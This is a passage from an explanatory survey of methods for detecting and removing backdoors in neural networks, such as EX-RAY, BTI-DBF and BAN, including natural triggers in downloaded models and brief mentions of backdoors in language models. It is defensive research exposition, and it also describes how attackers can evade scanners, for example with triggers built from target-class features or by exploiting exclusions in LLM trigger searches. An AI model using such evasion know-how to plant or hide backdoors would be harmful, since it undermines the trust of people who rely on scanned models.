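| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 | 63%, 87% |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 | 70%, 87% |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 | 51%, 81% |
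| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 | 44%, 86% |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 | 53%, 81% |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 | 71%, 100% |

In the TrojAI rounds, EX-RAY removed between 78% and 91% of the false alarms, but it also discarded between 15% and 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. The number of missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78 for round 2 polygons and from 30 to 119 for round 4 filters, though Liu and colleagues call the increase small. On ImageNet, EX-RAY removed all seven false alarms.

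The accuracy figures depend on the mix of clean and backdoored networks. In the round 4 polygon test, where EX-RAY reached 86% accuracy, calling every network clean would have been right 78% of the time. If one network in a thousand had a backdoor, then at the round 2 polygon error rates ABS would raise about 430 false alarms for each correct one, and ABS with EX-RAY would raise about 48.

After round 2, the organisers introduced adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to make it fail. This was meant to push similar classes further apart. At the same size limit, ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3, although Reese and colleagues later found stronger adversarial training among the clean models that detectors often misjudged. In round 4, the scanners received only two to five images per class, compared with 10 to 20 earlier. With so few images to test patterns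 on, ABS wrongly flagged at least 70% of the clean networks.

Liu and colleagues chose some settings using the same networks that appear in the table. They set the size limit for each round after seeing how it affected true and false detections. Larger limits let EX-RAY keep more backdoors but left more false alarms. For round 2 polygons, raising the limit from 900 to 1,600 pixels increased the backdoors found from 198 to 210 and the false alarms from 19 to 46. Taking masks from the last convolutional layer reduced the false alarms to 6 but also reduced the backdoors found to 141.

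The competition's leaderboard is a better test, because the organisers ran each scanner on networks that the teams couldn't see. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Adding EX-RAY raised ABS's score from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. The combination ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

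EX-RAY also reduced other scanners' false alarms, again with some loss of true detections. In the round 2 polygon test, it cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms on 552 clean networks from 332 to 73, but it also cut the scanner's true detections from 180 to 127. A team from SRI International, a research institute, had built a scanner that used a trained classifier to judge the results of its own trigger search. That scanner wrongly flagged only 17 of 158 clean networks. EX-RAY reduced the number to 9 and lost one of 120 true detections. EX-RAY can't recover a backdoor that the first scanner missed, so it is most useful after a scanner that finds nearly every backdoor but raises too many false alarms.

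### Simpler comparisons

A more obvious test would be to measure the distance between the network's activations for a victim image with the recovered pattern and its activations for a target image. A natural trigger contains features of the target, so this distance should be small. In the two road-sign networks, however, the distance was larger for the clean model 123 (0.74) than for the backdoored model 7 (0.59), the reverse of the expected order.

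This distance counts every feature, including those that don't affect the decision. Liu and colleagues therefore tried attribution methods, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output, and compared only the most important 10% of neurons. With one method, DeepLift, the distances were 0.21 for model 123 and 0.22 for model 7. A neuron that responds to blue, for example, can be important for recognising both octagons without helping to tell them apart. EX-RAY looks only for features that separate the two groups.

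The next table compares the methods on round 2 polygons. Integrated gradients and occlusion are two other attribution methods.

| Method used after ABS | Backdoors found, of 276 | False alarms, of 552 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 218 |
| Distance over all activations | 188 | 93 |
| Integrated gradients | 172 | 29 |
| DeepLift | 152 | 11 |
| Occlusion | 173 | 24 |
| One-way mask, victim to target | 157 | 19 |
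| One-way mask, target to victim | 134 | 4 |
| EX-RAY | 198 | 19 |

EX-RAY found more backdoors than any of the other filtering methods and left few false alarms. Its lead was smaller on round 2 filters, where it reached an accuracy of 87.4% and DeepLift reached 86.9%. On the few ImageNet networks, EX-RAY and the plain distance both separated every case correctly.

The one-way results partly match the argument for symmetry. A one-way mask should produce more false alarms, and it did in rounds 3 and 4. On round 4 polygons, the victim-to-target version found 107 backdoors with 82 false alarms, while EX-RAY found 105 with 53. But in round 2, both methods had the same number of false alarms, and the one-way version missed more backdoors.

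Shen and colleagues use symmetry differently, without looking inside the network. If two benign classes are similar, small patterns should turn each into the other. A planted trigger should make only one direction easy. In a clean round 4 network, their scanner found small patterns in both directions between two similar signs. In a backdoored network, a small pattern sent class 13 to class 1, but the reverse was much harder.

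Trigger sizes that Liu and colleagues published for two CIFAR-10 networks give a rough check on this idea. In the clean network, the smallest trigger had a size of 24 and turned class 3 into class 5 (cats into dogs in the usual numbering). The reverse trigger had a size of 33. In the backdoored network, turning cars into airplanes, which was the planted backdoor, took a trigger of size 21, and the reverse took 48. (The published grid's stated labelling appears to be reversed, so these figures follow the direction that fits the text.) The planted backdoor was therefore less symmetric, as expected. But turning ships into airplanes in the same network also took a trigger of size 21, and the reverse took 48, even though nobody had attacked that pair.

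The planted trigger may have spilled over to other classes. Every class in the backdoored network could be turned into airplanes with a trigger of size 40 or less, whereas in the clean network every class except ships needed at least 53. If so, the asymmetry would still indicate a real backdoor, but it would point to the wrong victim class as well as the right one. A backdoor planted between two already similar classes would also be hard to detect with this test, since either class would be easy to turn into the other.

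### Signs that are too similar and a trigger that fits in

Liu and colleagues examined one error of each kind. The first involved a clean network whose classes included two signs so similar that even their central symbols looked alike. Almost any small disturbance could turn one into the other. ABS found such a disturbance, but it didn't resemble anything that distinguishes the signs, so its mask didn't match the class mask and EX-RAY didn't remove the false alarm. Similar classes make a network look suspicious, and these two were too similar for EX-RAY to clear it.

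The second was a backdoored network in which one of the main differences between the victim and target signs was that one had a red border and the other a white one. The planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, which shared many features with this natural difference, so EX-RAY dismissed a real backdoor.

This second error follows from how the method defines a backdoor. Liu and colleagues say that an attack essentially works by causing misclassification with features foreign to the target class. By that definition, a planted trigger made of the target's own features is hardly a backdoor. *EX-RAY* labels triggers as natural or injected, which are terms for their origin, but its test measures their content. Origin and content usually agree because attackers usually choose foreign features.

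An attacker who knows about the test can choose a different kind of trigger. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues planted triggers cut from a picture of a dog in CIFAR-10 networks, with dog as the target label. They trained ten backdoored networks for each trigger size and also measured how well each trigger worked on clean networks.

| Trigger size, in pixels | Success on clean networks | Backdoored networks detected |
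|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 100% |
| 120 | 56% | 100% |
| 160 | 63% | 80% |
| 200 | 70% | 50% |

The false-alarm rate was 10% throughout. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest trigger isn't a meaningful attack, because it already makes clean networks classify 70% of images as dogs. That does limit how much the attacker gains, but a trigger that works almost every time is still more useful than one that works 70% of the time, and EX-RAY missed half of the networks trained to respond to the largest trigger.

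They also trained a network so that its internal activations for triggered images resembled those for real target images. At the strongest usable setting, ABS with EX-RAY still caught the backdoored network but wrongly flagged 65% of the clean ones. The attack doesn't change the clean networks, so these false alarms presumably arose because the scanner needed looser settings to catch the backdoored one. The attack also reduced the network's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

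The same choice arises when scanning language models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) recommends excluding words typical of the target class from the trigger search, because they are likely to cause false detections. An attacker could exploit this by using one of those words as the trigger.

### Triggers made of ordinary objects

Because EX-RAY evaluates triggers by content, it can also help find backdoors whose triggers are too large for a scanner that relies on size. Liu and colleagues tested three such attacks. In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car and an airplane, that together make the network output "bird". In a reflection attack, the trigger is a faint image of another object, as if someone had taken the picture through glass. In a hidden-trigger attack, the attacker slightly alters training images of the target class so that they look normal but produce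 the same internal activations as images with the trigger.

Finding such triggers requires a very large size limit. For composite triggers, ABS could change up to 600 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and it flagged all 20 clean networks along with the five backdoored ones. EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to four and kept all five detections. For reflections, it reduced false alarms from 17 to three without losing a detection. For hidden triggers on ImageNet, it reduced false alarms from 16 of 17 clean networks to three but lost the detection of one of six backdoors.

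The recovered patterns show what the masks were responding to. The pattern for the bird backdoor contained wheels, which birds don't have. In a clean network from the reflection test, ABS again produced antlers for the deer label, but this time EX-RAY classified them as a natural feature of deer rather than a backdoor.

These results understate how well ABS can perform, because it does badly with such large size limits. In the larger 2022 tests, Liu and colleagues used the best size limit they could find for ABS in each case. Half of the networks in each comparison were backdoored, so guessing would be right half the time.

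| Attack | Accuracy of ABS | Accuracy of ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, five image collections | 58–70% | 83–88% |
| Reflection, six settings | 55–68% | 80–85% |
| Hidden trigger | 68% | 85% |

Across the composite tests, EX-RAY raised the number of backdoored networks found from 71 to 92 out of 100 and reduced false alarms on 100 clean networks from 45 to 21. It had only removed warnings in the TrojAI rounds, but here it allowed ABS to search for much larger patterns without accepting every one of them.

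One composite backdoor made a face recogniser identify George H. W. Bush as his son George W. Bush whenever Barbara Bush was also in the picture. ABS recovered a pattern that caused this mistake from the backdoored network, and another from a clean network. Both looked like noise, so a person could not have told which was natural. But the clean network's pattern changed only features that distinguish father from son, while the backdoored network's pattern mostly changed other features.

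### Which triggers can be removed

If natural and injected triggers differ in more than how they arose, a network should also respond differently to attempts to remove them. Liu and colleagues tested this on five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. They stamped the recovered triggers on images of the victim class, kept the correct labels and retrained the networks on these images. They then measured the size of the smallest trigger that still worked, because a larger minimum means the weakness has become harder to exploit.

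| | Natural triggers | Injected triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trigger size before repair | 25.8 | 19 |
| Mean trigger size after repair | 60.2 | 97 |
| Accuracy before repair | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy after repair | 85.9% | 85.4% |

With the same repair budget, the injected triggers became about five times larger and the natural ones a little more than doubled in size. Repairing the natural triggers also reduced accuracy more, by 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0 for the injected ones.

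One would expect this if the network needs natural features for its ordinary work. It can stop responding to a planted patch without getting worse at recognising cars, but it needs the features that identify dogs in order to recognise them. In the clean network, the cat-to-dog trigger grew only from 24 to 59, which was still among the smallest sizes for any pair of classes. In the backdoored network, the car-to-airplane trigger grew from 21 to 106, above the average for all pairs.

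The experiment used only ten networks, and Liu and colleagues say it offers initial insights. They also warn that trigger size may be a poor measure of repair for triggers made of ordinary objects. A planted trigger that used the target's own features, like the red polygon, might be as hard to remove as a natural one, but they didn't test that.

Because of this difference, they advise users to reject a model with an injected backdoor but say that users can keep using one with natural triggers if they take precautions. They also suggest that publishers report which classes a model treats as similar, so that users know where to expect natural triggers. If the two classes don't look alike to a person, a natural trigger may mean that some feature was too common in the training images, and better data could reduce the problem. Better data would not help much with two octagonal signs that differ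 only in a small symbol, because the network has to rely on the symbol to tell them apart.

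## An intrusion detector whose backdoor resembles an important feature

A network intrusion detector sorts records of computer traffic into harmless and malicious. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trained two such detectors with backdoors that made malicious traffic pass as harmless. They observed that a trigger affects the prediction through abnormally strong paths from input to output. A legitimate feature that is very important to the prediction looks similar, and their method relies on a human analyst to tell the two apart.

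Each record uses 121 numbers to describe a connection. One of these, TTL_max, is the highest "time to live" value among the connection's packets. Time to live is a counter that limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. In the clean data, TTL_max ranged from 62 to 64. For the first backdoor, the researchers set it to 66 as a trigger in 1% of the records. Half of these altered records were malicious, and the researchers relabelled those as harmless. The trained detector recognised 91% of malicious connections without the trigger but only 5% of those with it.

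### Following the active paths

The detector has three hidden layers of ReLU neurons and about 10,500 weights. For any given record, some neurons have an activation of zero and pass nothing on. The connections that still link an input to the output through active neurons are called active paths. While the set of active neurons stays the same, the network's output score is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weight β_j of input *j* is the product of the weights along each of its active paths, added up over all those paths. The contribution of the input is

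φ_j = β_j · x_j.

Suppose a hidden neuron calculates max(0, TTL_max − 65) and feeds the "harmless" score with a weight of 20. At a TTL_max of 64, the neuron is off and the contribution through it is zero. At 66, the neuron turns on and the contribution is 20 · 66 = 1,320, but the score rises by only 20 because the neuron's bias cancels the other 1,300. The contribution therefore shows clearly that the neuron has turned on, but it can greatly exaggerate the neuron's effect on the score.

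The method calculates these contributions for records that the detector classified as harmless, then clusters records with similar contributions. It treats the largest cluster as normal and looks for features whose average contribution in the other clusters differs most from normal. A trigger should stand out because it contributes in much the same way to every record that contains it, while the contributions of other features vary.

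In the first experiment, the algorithm found two groups that differed most in TTL_max. All 3,233 records in the smaller group had a TTL_max of 66, compared with three of about 38,600 in the larger one. Triggered records made up about 8% of the two groups combined, so the algorithm may have had an easier task than the 1% poisoning rate suggests.

The second backdoor required both a TTL_max of 66 and a lowest TTL of 61. It was even more effective, as the detector missed every malicious connection that carried the trigger. But the groups were less distinct, and 430 of the 3,573 triggered records ended up in the normal group. The two features shared the effect, so each stood out less. Høyheim and colleagues conclude that the method may be less reliable for triggers that use several features.

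### What the analyst has to decide

The analyst uses the clustering to choose which feature to examine, then checks the original records for suspicious patterns, such as one value that keeps recurring. TTL_max isn't normally a key sign of whether traffic is malicious, so a detector that classifies any connection with a value of 66 as benign is suspicious. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from correlations between features.

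An accidental correlation could easily produce the same result. Windows computers usually send packets with a starting TTL of 128, while Linux computers usually start at 64. If every Windows computer in the training data happened to be harmless, the detector could learn to associate high values with harmless traffic. Records from those computers might then form a separate group in which TTL_max stood out. Setting the value to 128 in malicious records would confirm that it makes the detector misclassify them, but wouldn't show that anyone had planted the weakness. An analyst who knows about operating systems could recognise the cause.

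The method needs data that contains the trigger, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. It doesn't need a separate clean data set. Both experiments used backdoored detectors, so they don't show how often a clean detector would produce a suspicious group.

Høyheim and colleagues also removed the backdoors without retraining. They deleted connections from the suspicious inputs to the first hidden layer if those connections belonged to paths that the triggered group used often. Recognition of malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5% to 91% in the first detector and from 0% to 90% in the second. Recognition of malicious traffic without the trigger stayed at about 91% in both.

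Removing these paths did the detectors little harm, which is some evidence that they weren't needed for ordinary traffic. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues repaired networks in the EX-RAY work, removing natural triggers reduced accuracy more than removing injected ones. But a detector could probably also do without an accidental shortcut like the Windows one, so harmless removal doesn't prove that someone planted the feature.

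### Two populations in one neuron

Earlier work on image classifiers looked for a similar separation inside individual neurons. ABS stimulates a neuron and measures the effect on the output, whereas Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), examined how each neuron responds to different inputs. They recorded the neuron's pre-activation, the sum it calculates before applying ReLU. For most neurons, the values from many images formed roughly a bell curve, and adding the trigger hardly changed it. In a compromised neuron, the values from clean and poisoned images formed two separate curves.

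The first test needs the poisoned training set. It rescales each neuron's values to the same variance and calculates their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. A bell curve has the highest entropy for a given variance, so a mixture of two different bell curves has lower entropy. The test flags neurons whose entropy is far below their layer's average.

A strong benign feature could produce the same signature. A tenth of the images in CIFAR-10 show deer, so a neuron that responds strongly to antlers might also have two populations, one from images with antlers and one from everything else. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images by default, so the antler population could be almost as large as a planted one.

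Their second test needs only clean images, but the network must use batch normalisation. This common technique rescales each neuron's values with a mean and variance stored during training. If the training data included poisoned images, the stored figures reflect them too. The test compares the stored mean m and standard deviation s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ measured on clean images:

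log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − ½.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, is zero when their means and standard deviations match. Suppose a neuron's clean values have a mean of 0 and its poisoned values a mean of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the training images are poisoned, the divergence is 0.28. At 1%, it falls to about 0.012, a much weaker signal of poisoning.

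Antlers shouldn't cause a false alarm in this test if they are as common in the clean images as they were in training. The test comes closer than most to examining how a behaviour arose, because it compares the user's data with a record of the training data. But the test also flags harmless differences, such as a website's logo that appears only in the training photographs.

Zheng and colleagues used the tests to repair backdoored networks. On CIFAR-10, seven attacks had success rates between 94% and 100%. Removing the neurons flagged by the first test cut these rates to at most 9%, and removing those flagged by the second cut them to at most 7%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which means few of the removed neurons can have been essential to normal classification. For three of the attacks, the second test needed only ten clean images. But both tests are relative, like ABS's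 ranking, so they can also flag neurons in a clean network.

### Separating benign features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, started with the features that a network needs for its ordinary work and looked for the trigger in what was left. Like EX-RAY, their method, BTI-DBF, splits the network into a feature part g and a label part h. It then finds a mask m that minimises

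L(h(m · g(x)), y) − L(h((1 − m) · g(x)), y)

over clean images x with correct labels y, where L is the classification error. The features inside the mask should be enough to classify the images correctly, and the remaining features should lead to wrong answers.

In the second step, BTI-DBF trains another network to alter images slightly, keeping the features inside the mask unchanged while changing the rest as much as possible. The suspected target label is the one the classifier gives most often to the altered images, so the method doesn't need a separate search for each label.

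On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF identified the correct target label in 98% to 100% of runs for each of six attacks. Neural Cleanse did so in only 16% to 18% of runs for three of them. Without its first step, which separates the benign features, BTI-DBF's rate fell to between 22% and 68%.

These tests used only backdoored networks. In principle, antlers should end up inside the mask because they help the network recognise deer. But altering the features outside the mask can still favour one label in a clean network, so identifying the most common label doesn't establish that a backdoor exists.

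Yang and colleagues later found that BTI-DBF, as published, flagged every clean network as backdoored. They added a cut-off, and when they set it strictly, BTI-DBF correctly classified 40% of clean CIFAR-10 networks. The same cut-off lowered the detection rate for a small-patch backdoor from 72% to 12%. The backdoor was especially hard to find because the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images.

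By contrast, *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that BTI-DBF raised no false alarms on 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, but detected only five of 20 small-patch backdoors and none of 20 whose trigger was a faint noise pattern. The original tests didn't cover clean networks, so the two groups may have used different rules for what counted as a detection.

Xu, Liu and colleagues traced the missed backdoors to the mask. The formula doesn't limit the mask's size, so the mask can grow until it contains every feature. The remainder is then empty, and a network that receives only zeros will mostly give wrong answers, which the second term rewards. Adding a penalty on the mask's size raised detections from 5 to 18 for the small patch and from 0 to all 20 for the noise.

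They also found that the small patch left weaker traces among the remaining features than more elaborate triggers did. A method that looks for the most prominent difference can therefore miss a simple backdoor that Neural Cleanse finds easily.

### Disturbing the weights

BAN, the alternative that Xu, Liu and colleagues proposed, changes the network's weights and biases. On CIFAR-10, it multiplies each by a factor of up to 1.3, choosing the factors that cause the most errors on clean images. The errors should spread over many labels in a clean network, but in a backdoored one the changes also affect compromised neurons, so many of the errors should go to the target label. BAN then removes the features inside the benign mask to make this pattern clearer.

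The table adds up the results for three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 clean networks of each type and 20 for each of five attacks. FeatureRE and Unicorn also search for triggers through a network's internal features.

| Method | Clean networks flagged, of 60 | Backdoored networks found, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 158 |
| TABOR | 0 | 153 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 211 |
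| Unicorn | 20 | 243 |
| BTI-DBF with the mask penalty | 9 | 260 |
| BAN | 0 | 290 |

Unicorn flagged every clean network as backdoored with its default settings, so the researchers adjusted those settings before this comparison. BAN needed clean images equal to 1% of the training set, or about 500 for CIFAR-10.

BAN's mechanism doesn't rule out false alarms from strong benign features. A neuron that detects antlers is mostly inactive on pictures of frogs and trucks, as a compromised neuron is on clean images, and changing the weights could activate either. BAN probably avoids false alarms when every class has features of similar strength, because the errors then spread across classes. A network with one unusually distinctive class would be a harder test than 60 networks trained on the same ten classes.

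### Suppressing each class's own features

In 2025, Yang and colleagues addressed distinctive classes with class subspace orthogonalization, an addition to existing scanners. It learns a mask of typical features for each class from ten clean images, then penalises the scanner's search when the features it produces resemble those of the label under test. A benign feature missing from the ten images can escape this penalty.

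The idea works exactly in a linear classifier where each clean class's weights are a combination of its training examples. If the search may only move perpendicular to those examples, it can't raise a clean class's score. It can still raise the target label's score, because that label's weights also include poisoned examples.

Yang and colleagues added the penalty to a scanner that searches for an input that maximizes one label's lead over the others. On CIFAR-10, the share of clean networks it passed rose from 86% to 96%. Its detection rate for a small-patch backdoor that affected one source class rose from 66% to 96%. With the penalty, Neural Cleanse also found more backdoors in most of the tests, but the share of clean CIFAR-10 networks it passed fell from 72% to 70%.

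The method did well when the trigger consisted of the target label's own features. Yang and colleagues blended pieces of a dog's face into training images and labelled them as dogs. At the strongest setting, the similarity between triggered images and real dogs was 0.64, close to the 0.67 among real dogs. The scanner still found the backdoor in 90% of trials. Perhaps the network had learned to respond to the pieces more strongly than recognising dogs required.

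*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* also points to the speed of the search as a possible clue. The researchers suspect that the search converges at different speeds for natural features and planted triggers, even if it ends at similar scores. On a collection of digits where natural features behaved like triggers, their detector reached up to 97% accuracy after they tuned settings such as the length of the search. The tuning relied on knowledge of the data that a user may not have.

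### Different patterns for the same backdoor

The pattern that many scanners recover may activate a real backdoor even if it doesn't look like something an attacker would plant. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that very different patterns can activate the same backdoor. A network compresses a huge number of possible images into far fewer internal features, so many changes to the pixels can have the same internal effect.

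They measured the average shift that a planted trigger causes in the features just before the last layer:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖,

where μ_trig and μ_clean are the average features of images with and without the trigger. When they moved the features of 100 clean images in this direction, the average probability of the target label rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

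They then searched for small changes to each image that favoured the target label and also moved the image's features along d. On CIFAR-10, these alternative triggers succeeded on 92% to 100% of images. After BAN's repair method reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 9% and 21%, newly optimised alternatives still worked on 74% to 87% of images.

It is less certain that the alternative triggers use the planted backdoor. Abad and colleagues tailored a change to each image, and such changes can also fool clean networks. They confirmed that the planted triggers fail on clean networks but don't report searching for alternative triggers there. On backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, a plain search that ignored d succeeded on 94% to 100% of images when allowed to change the pixels by the same amount. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a plain search might make a network classify a cat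 as a dog through ordinary dog features instead of the backdoor.

Movement along d isn't conclusive either. Just before the last layer, d strongly raises the target label's score, so an image that reaches the label through natural features may also move partly along d.

The result means a scanner can't conclude that a network is clean just because a pattern looks strange. A pattern that resembles noise, or even a wing, might still work through a planted backdoor. This is another reason to compare patterns by their effects inside the network, as EX-RAY does, instead of by how they look.

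Abad and colleagues conclude that detection should be easier than people assumed, because a scanner needs to find only some pattern that activates the backdoor, not the original trigger itself. But the scanner must still distinguish that pattern from one that exploits a natural feature, and calculating d requires the planted trigger.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explores a possible way around this for language models. It trains a classifier on ten internal features from a model with one known backdoor to recognise prompts that contain a trigger. If different backdoors use the same features, the classifier should also recognise triggers that were not in its training data. It could still raise a false alarm if an ordinary prompt activated those features.

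## Ordinary features that act as triggers in 56 downloaded models and in ImageNet

The antler example showed that a clean network can contain a working trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) investigated how common such triggers are. They took 20 kinds of injected backdoor from earlier research and looked for natural counterparts in 56 publicly downloadable models. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

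Twenty of the models classify ImageNet photographs and come from PyTorch's official website. Another 20 classify CIFAR-10 images and come from two popular GitHub collections. The rest are 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), the peer-reviewed version by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, leaves out the two program-analysis models but gives the same total. The researchers trusted these sources and did not inspect the training data, so they assumed that nobody had tampered with the models. That assumption seems safe, since similar weaknesses turned up everywhere.

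One of the triggers, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels (0.9% of the picture), makes an ImageNet classifier assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture.

### What counts as a trigger

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four conditions, none of which concerns who caused the weakness. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs. The trigger must make it give the attacker's label. The same transformation must work on most inputs of the victim class. A person must still give the altered input its original label, even if they notice the trigger.

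The last condition is meant to rule out trivial cases, such as covering a cat with a picture of an airplane. But a program can't ask a person about every image, so the researchers replaced the condition with a limit on the size of the change:

D(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β.

Here g is the trigger, a function that alters the input x. The function h converts an image into whatever the limit applies to, such as pixels or internal features. D measures the distance between the original and altered versions, and β is the largest distance allowed. Tao and colleagues set β to the size of the corresponding injected trigger, so a natural patch could be no larger than a typical injected one.

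This gave them four classes of image trigger, according to what the limit restricts: the number of changed pixels, the overall change in pixel values, the largest change to any pixel, or the change in internal features. For each class, they searched for the trigger that minimises

ℓ(f(g(x)), y_t) + λ · k · (D/β)^b,

where ℓ is the classification error for the target label y_t, λ and k are weights, and b is greater than 1, so the penalty climbs steeply around the limit. For patches and similar triggers, g uses the same mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse, except that both may vary from image to image. For changes to the whole picture, g translates the image into features, alters them with one convolutional layer and translates the result back.

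The table gives average success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The universal figures use each model's best result among five or six target labels.

| What the limit restricts | Trigger | Universal | Label-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | Fixed patch | 88% | 95% |
| Number of changed pixels | Patch that varies with the image | 84% | 89% |
| Number of changed pixels | Small marks whose shape also varies | 58% | 47% |
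| Number of changed pixels | Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Overall pixel change | Slight warping | 32% | 45% |
| Overall pixel change | Faint noise that encodes a message | 96% | 91% |
| Largest change to a pixel | Blended-in picture or pattern | 86% | 95% |
| Largest change to a pixel | Reflection | 80% | 84% |
| Largest change to a pixel | Stripes | 69% | 73% |
| Change in features | Photo filter | 68% | 68% |
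| Change in features | Sunrise colouring | 90% | 97% |

The fourth row shows that the size limit doesn't exclude every trivial case. The injected version of this trigger combines halves of two pictures, so the search could replace 50% of the image. Tao and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because half a picture from another class is very likely to change the classification. A person might well stop calling a picture a car if half of it showed an airplane, so many of these triggers probably meet the practical definition but not the original one. The total of 315 appears to include them.

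The main finding holds without them. Every CIFAR-10 model had a universal patch, covering at most about 6% of the picture, that worked on at least 75% of test images. Only warping had no convincing natural counterpart, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the absence of such distortions in real images. They also used their definition to predict a kind of trigger that wasn't on their list. It changes the image's frequencies (how rapidly brightness varies across the picture) and looks like raindrops or ripples. It worked on an average of 89% of images in 20 CIFAR-10 models.

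These figures weaken the case for judging a model by the success rate of a recovered pattern. With the same size limit, the patterns ABS recovered had success rates of at most 80% on clean CIFAR-10 networks and at least 90% on backdoored ones. Tao and colleagues found patches with success rates of 90% or more in 11 of their 20 supposedly clean models. They searched with 100 images, whereas ABS used ten, and they tested different models. Still, the ABS search may have been too weak to find the best natural triggers, which would explain part of the gap it reported between clean and backdoored networks.

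The researchers also ran three existing scanners on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53, and a newer method called DualTanh found 65. All of them were patches, so the gap between 65 and 315 is mostly due to how many kinds of trigger each method looked for. These discoveries count as successes here, though all of them would have counted as false alarms in the earlier tests.

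### Why different models share a trigger

Tao and colleagues first attributed natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, then tested them on five other models. Most still worked on more than 70% of images. The weakest, a universal trigger that changed internal features, worked on about half the images in some models. Random guessing would reach 10%.

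For the 2024 version, they trained three models on random 80% samples of the same data and built a patch for each. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked on 81% to 96% of images when transferred to the other two models. But any two of these samples would share about four fifths of their images, so the experiment shows only that the triggers survive small changes to the data, not that the data caused them. A stronger test would be to train on independently collected photographs of the same ten classes, or to remove the suspected feature and see whether the trigger disappears. The later paper more cautiously calls the data set an important factor.

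Most triggers also worked better on models from the same architecture family than on others. Tao and colleagues compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Triggers built on the ResNet rarely worked on the transformer. A trigger built on the transformer to make models classify dogs as cats worked on 80% of images in the transformer and 72% in the ResNet. It showed recognisable features of cats, while the trigger built on the ResNet looked like random pixels.

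This suggests that the 315 natural triggers are a mixture. Some, like the antlers, contain real class features that many networks learn. Others exploit peculiarities of one kind of network and don't look like anything in the training images. A check that dismisses patterns that occur in genuine photographs would rule out only the first group.

Training settings had a smaller effect. The researchers retrained one ResNet repeatedly, changing a single setting each time. Smaller batches (fewer images per training step) reduced the success of existing triggers by around 20%, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more. Existing triggers might become less effective even if the retrained model had new weaknesses of its own.

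### Defences made for planted backdoors

Several standard defences failed against natural triggers. STRIP, for example, lays clean pictures over an incoming image and checks whether the prediction changes, because a planted trigger tends to force its label regardless of what else is visible. When Tao and colleagues applied STRIP to universal natural patches, it missed fewer than 20% of triggers in only three of 20 ImageNet models, or four according to the later version of the paper.

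Another defence, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, then briefly retrains the network. It had almost no effect on natural patches. Tao and colleagues attribute both failures to natural triggers using features the network learned for its ordinary work. Clean pictures laid over a natural trigger contain similar features, which makes the trigger hard to recognise, and pruning leaves the neurons the trigger depends on.

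If that explanation is right, natural and planted triggers usually work differently inside a network, and a user could treat a trigger that survives fine-pruning as more likely to be natural. The user could still be wrong, because an attacker who built a trigger from ordinary features might also use neurons that pruning doesn't remove.

Tao and colleagues also tested a published method that smooths a poisoned classifier to reveal its trigger. Its inventors had reported that it doesn't find working triggers in clean classifiers. Tao and colleagues confirmed this on one clean ImageNet model, where the recovered patterns worked on only about 2% of images. They counted this as a failure to find natural backdoors, though it is the result someone looking for tampering would want.

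Retraining a model on natural triggers with the correct labels, known as hardening, worked for some kinds of trigger. In one CIFAR-10 model, hardening against patches cut their success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. It was much less effective against sunrise colouring, whose success rate fell from 90% to 73%. Hardening against feature changes cut the success rate of sunrise colouring to 36%, but that of patches only to 82%. A trigger consisting of half of another picture still worked every time.

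### Cats in hats and a tennis ball

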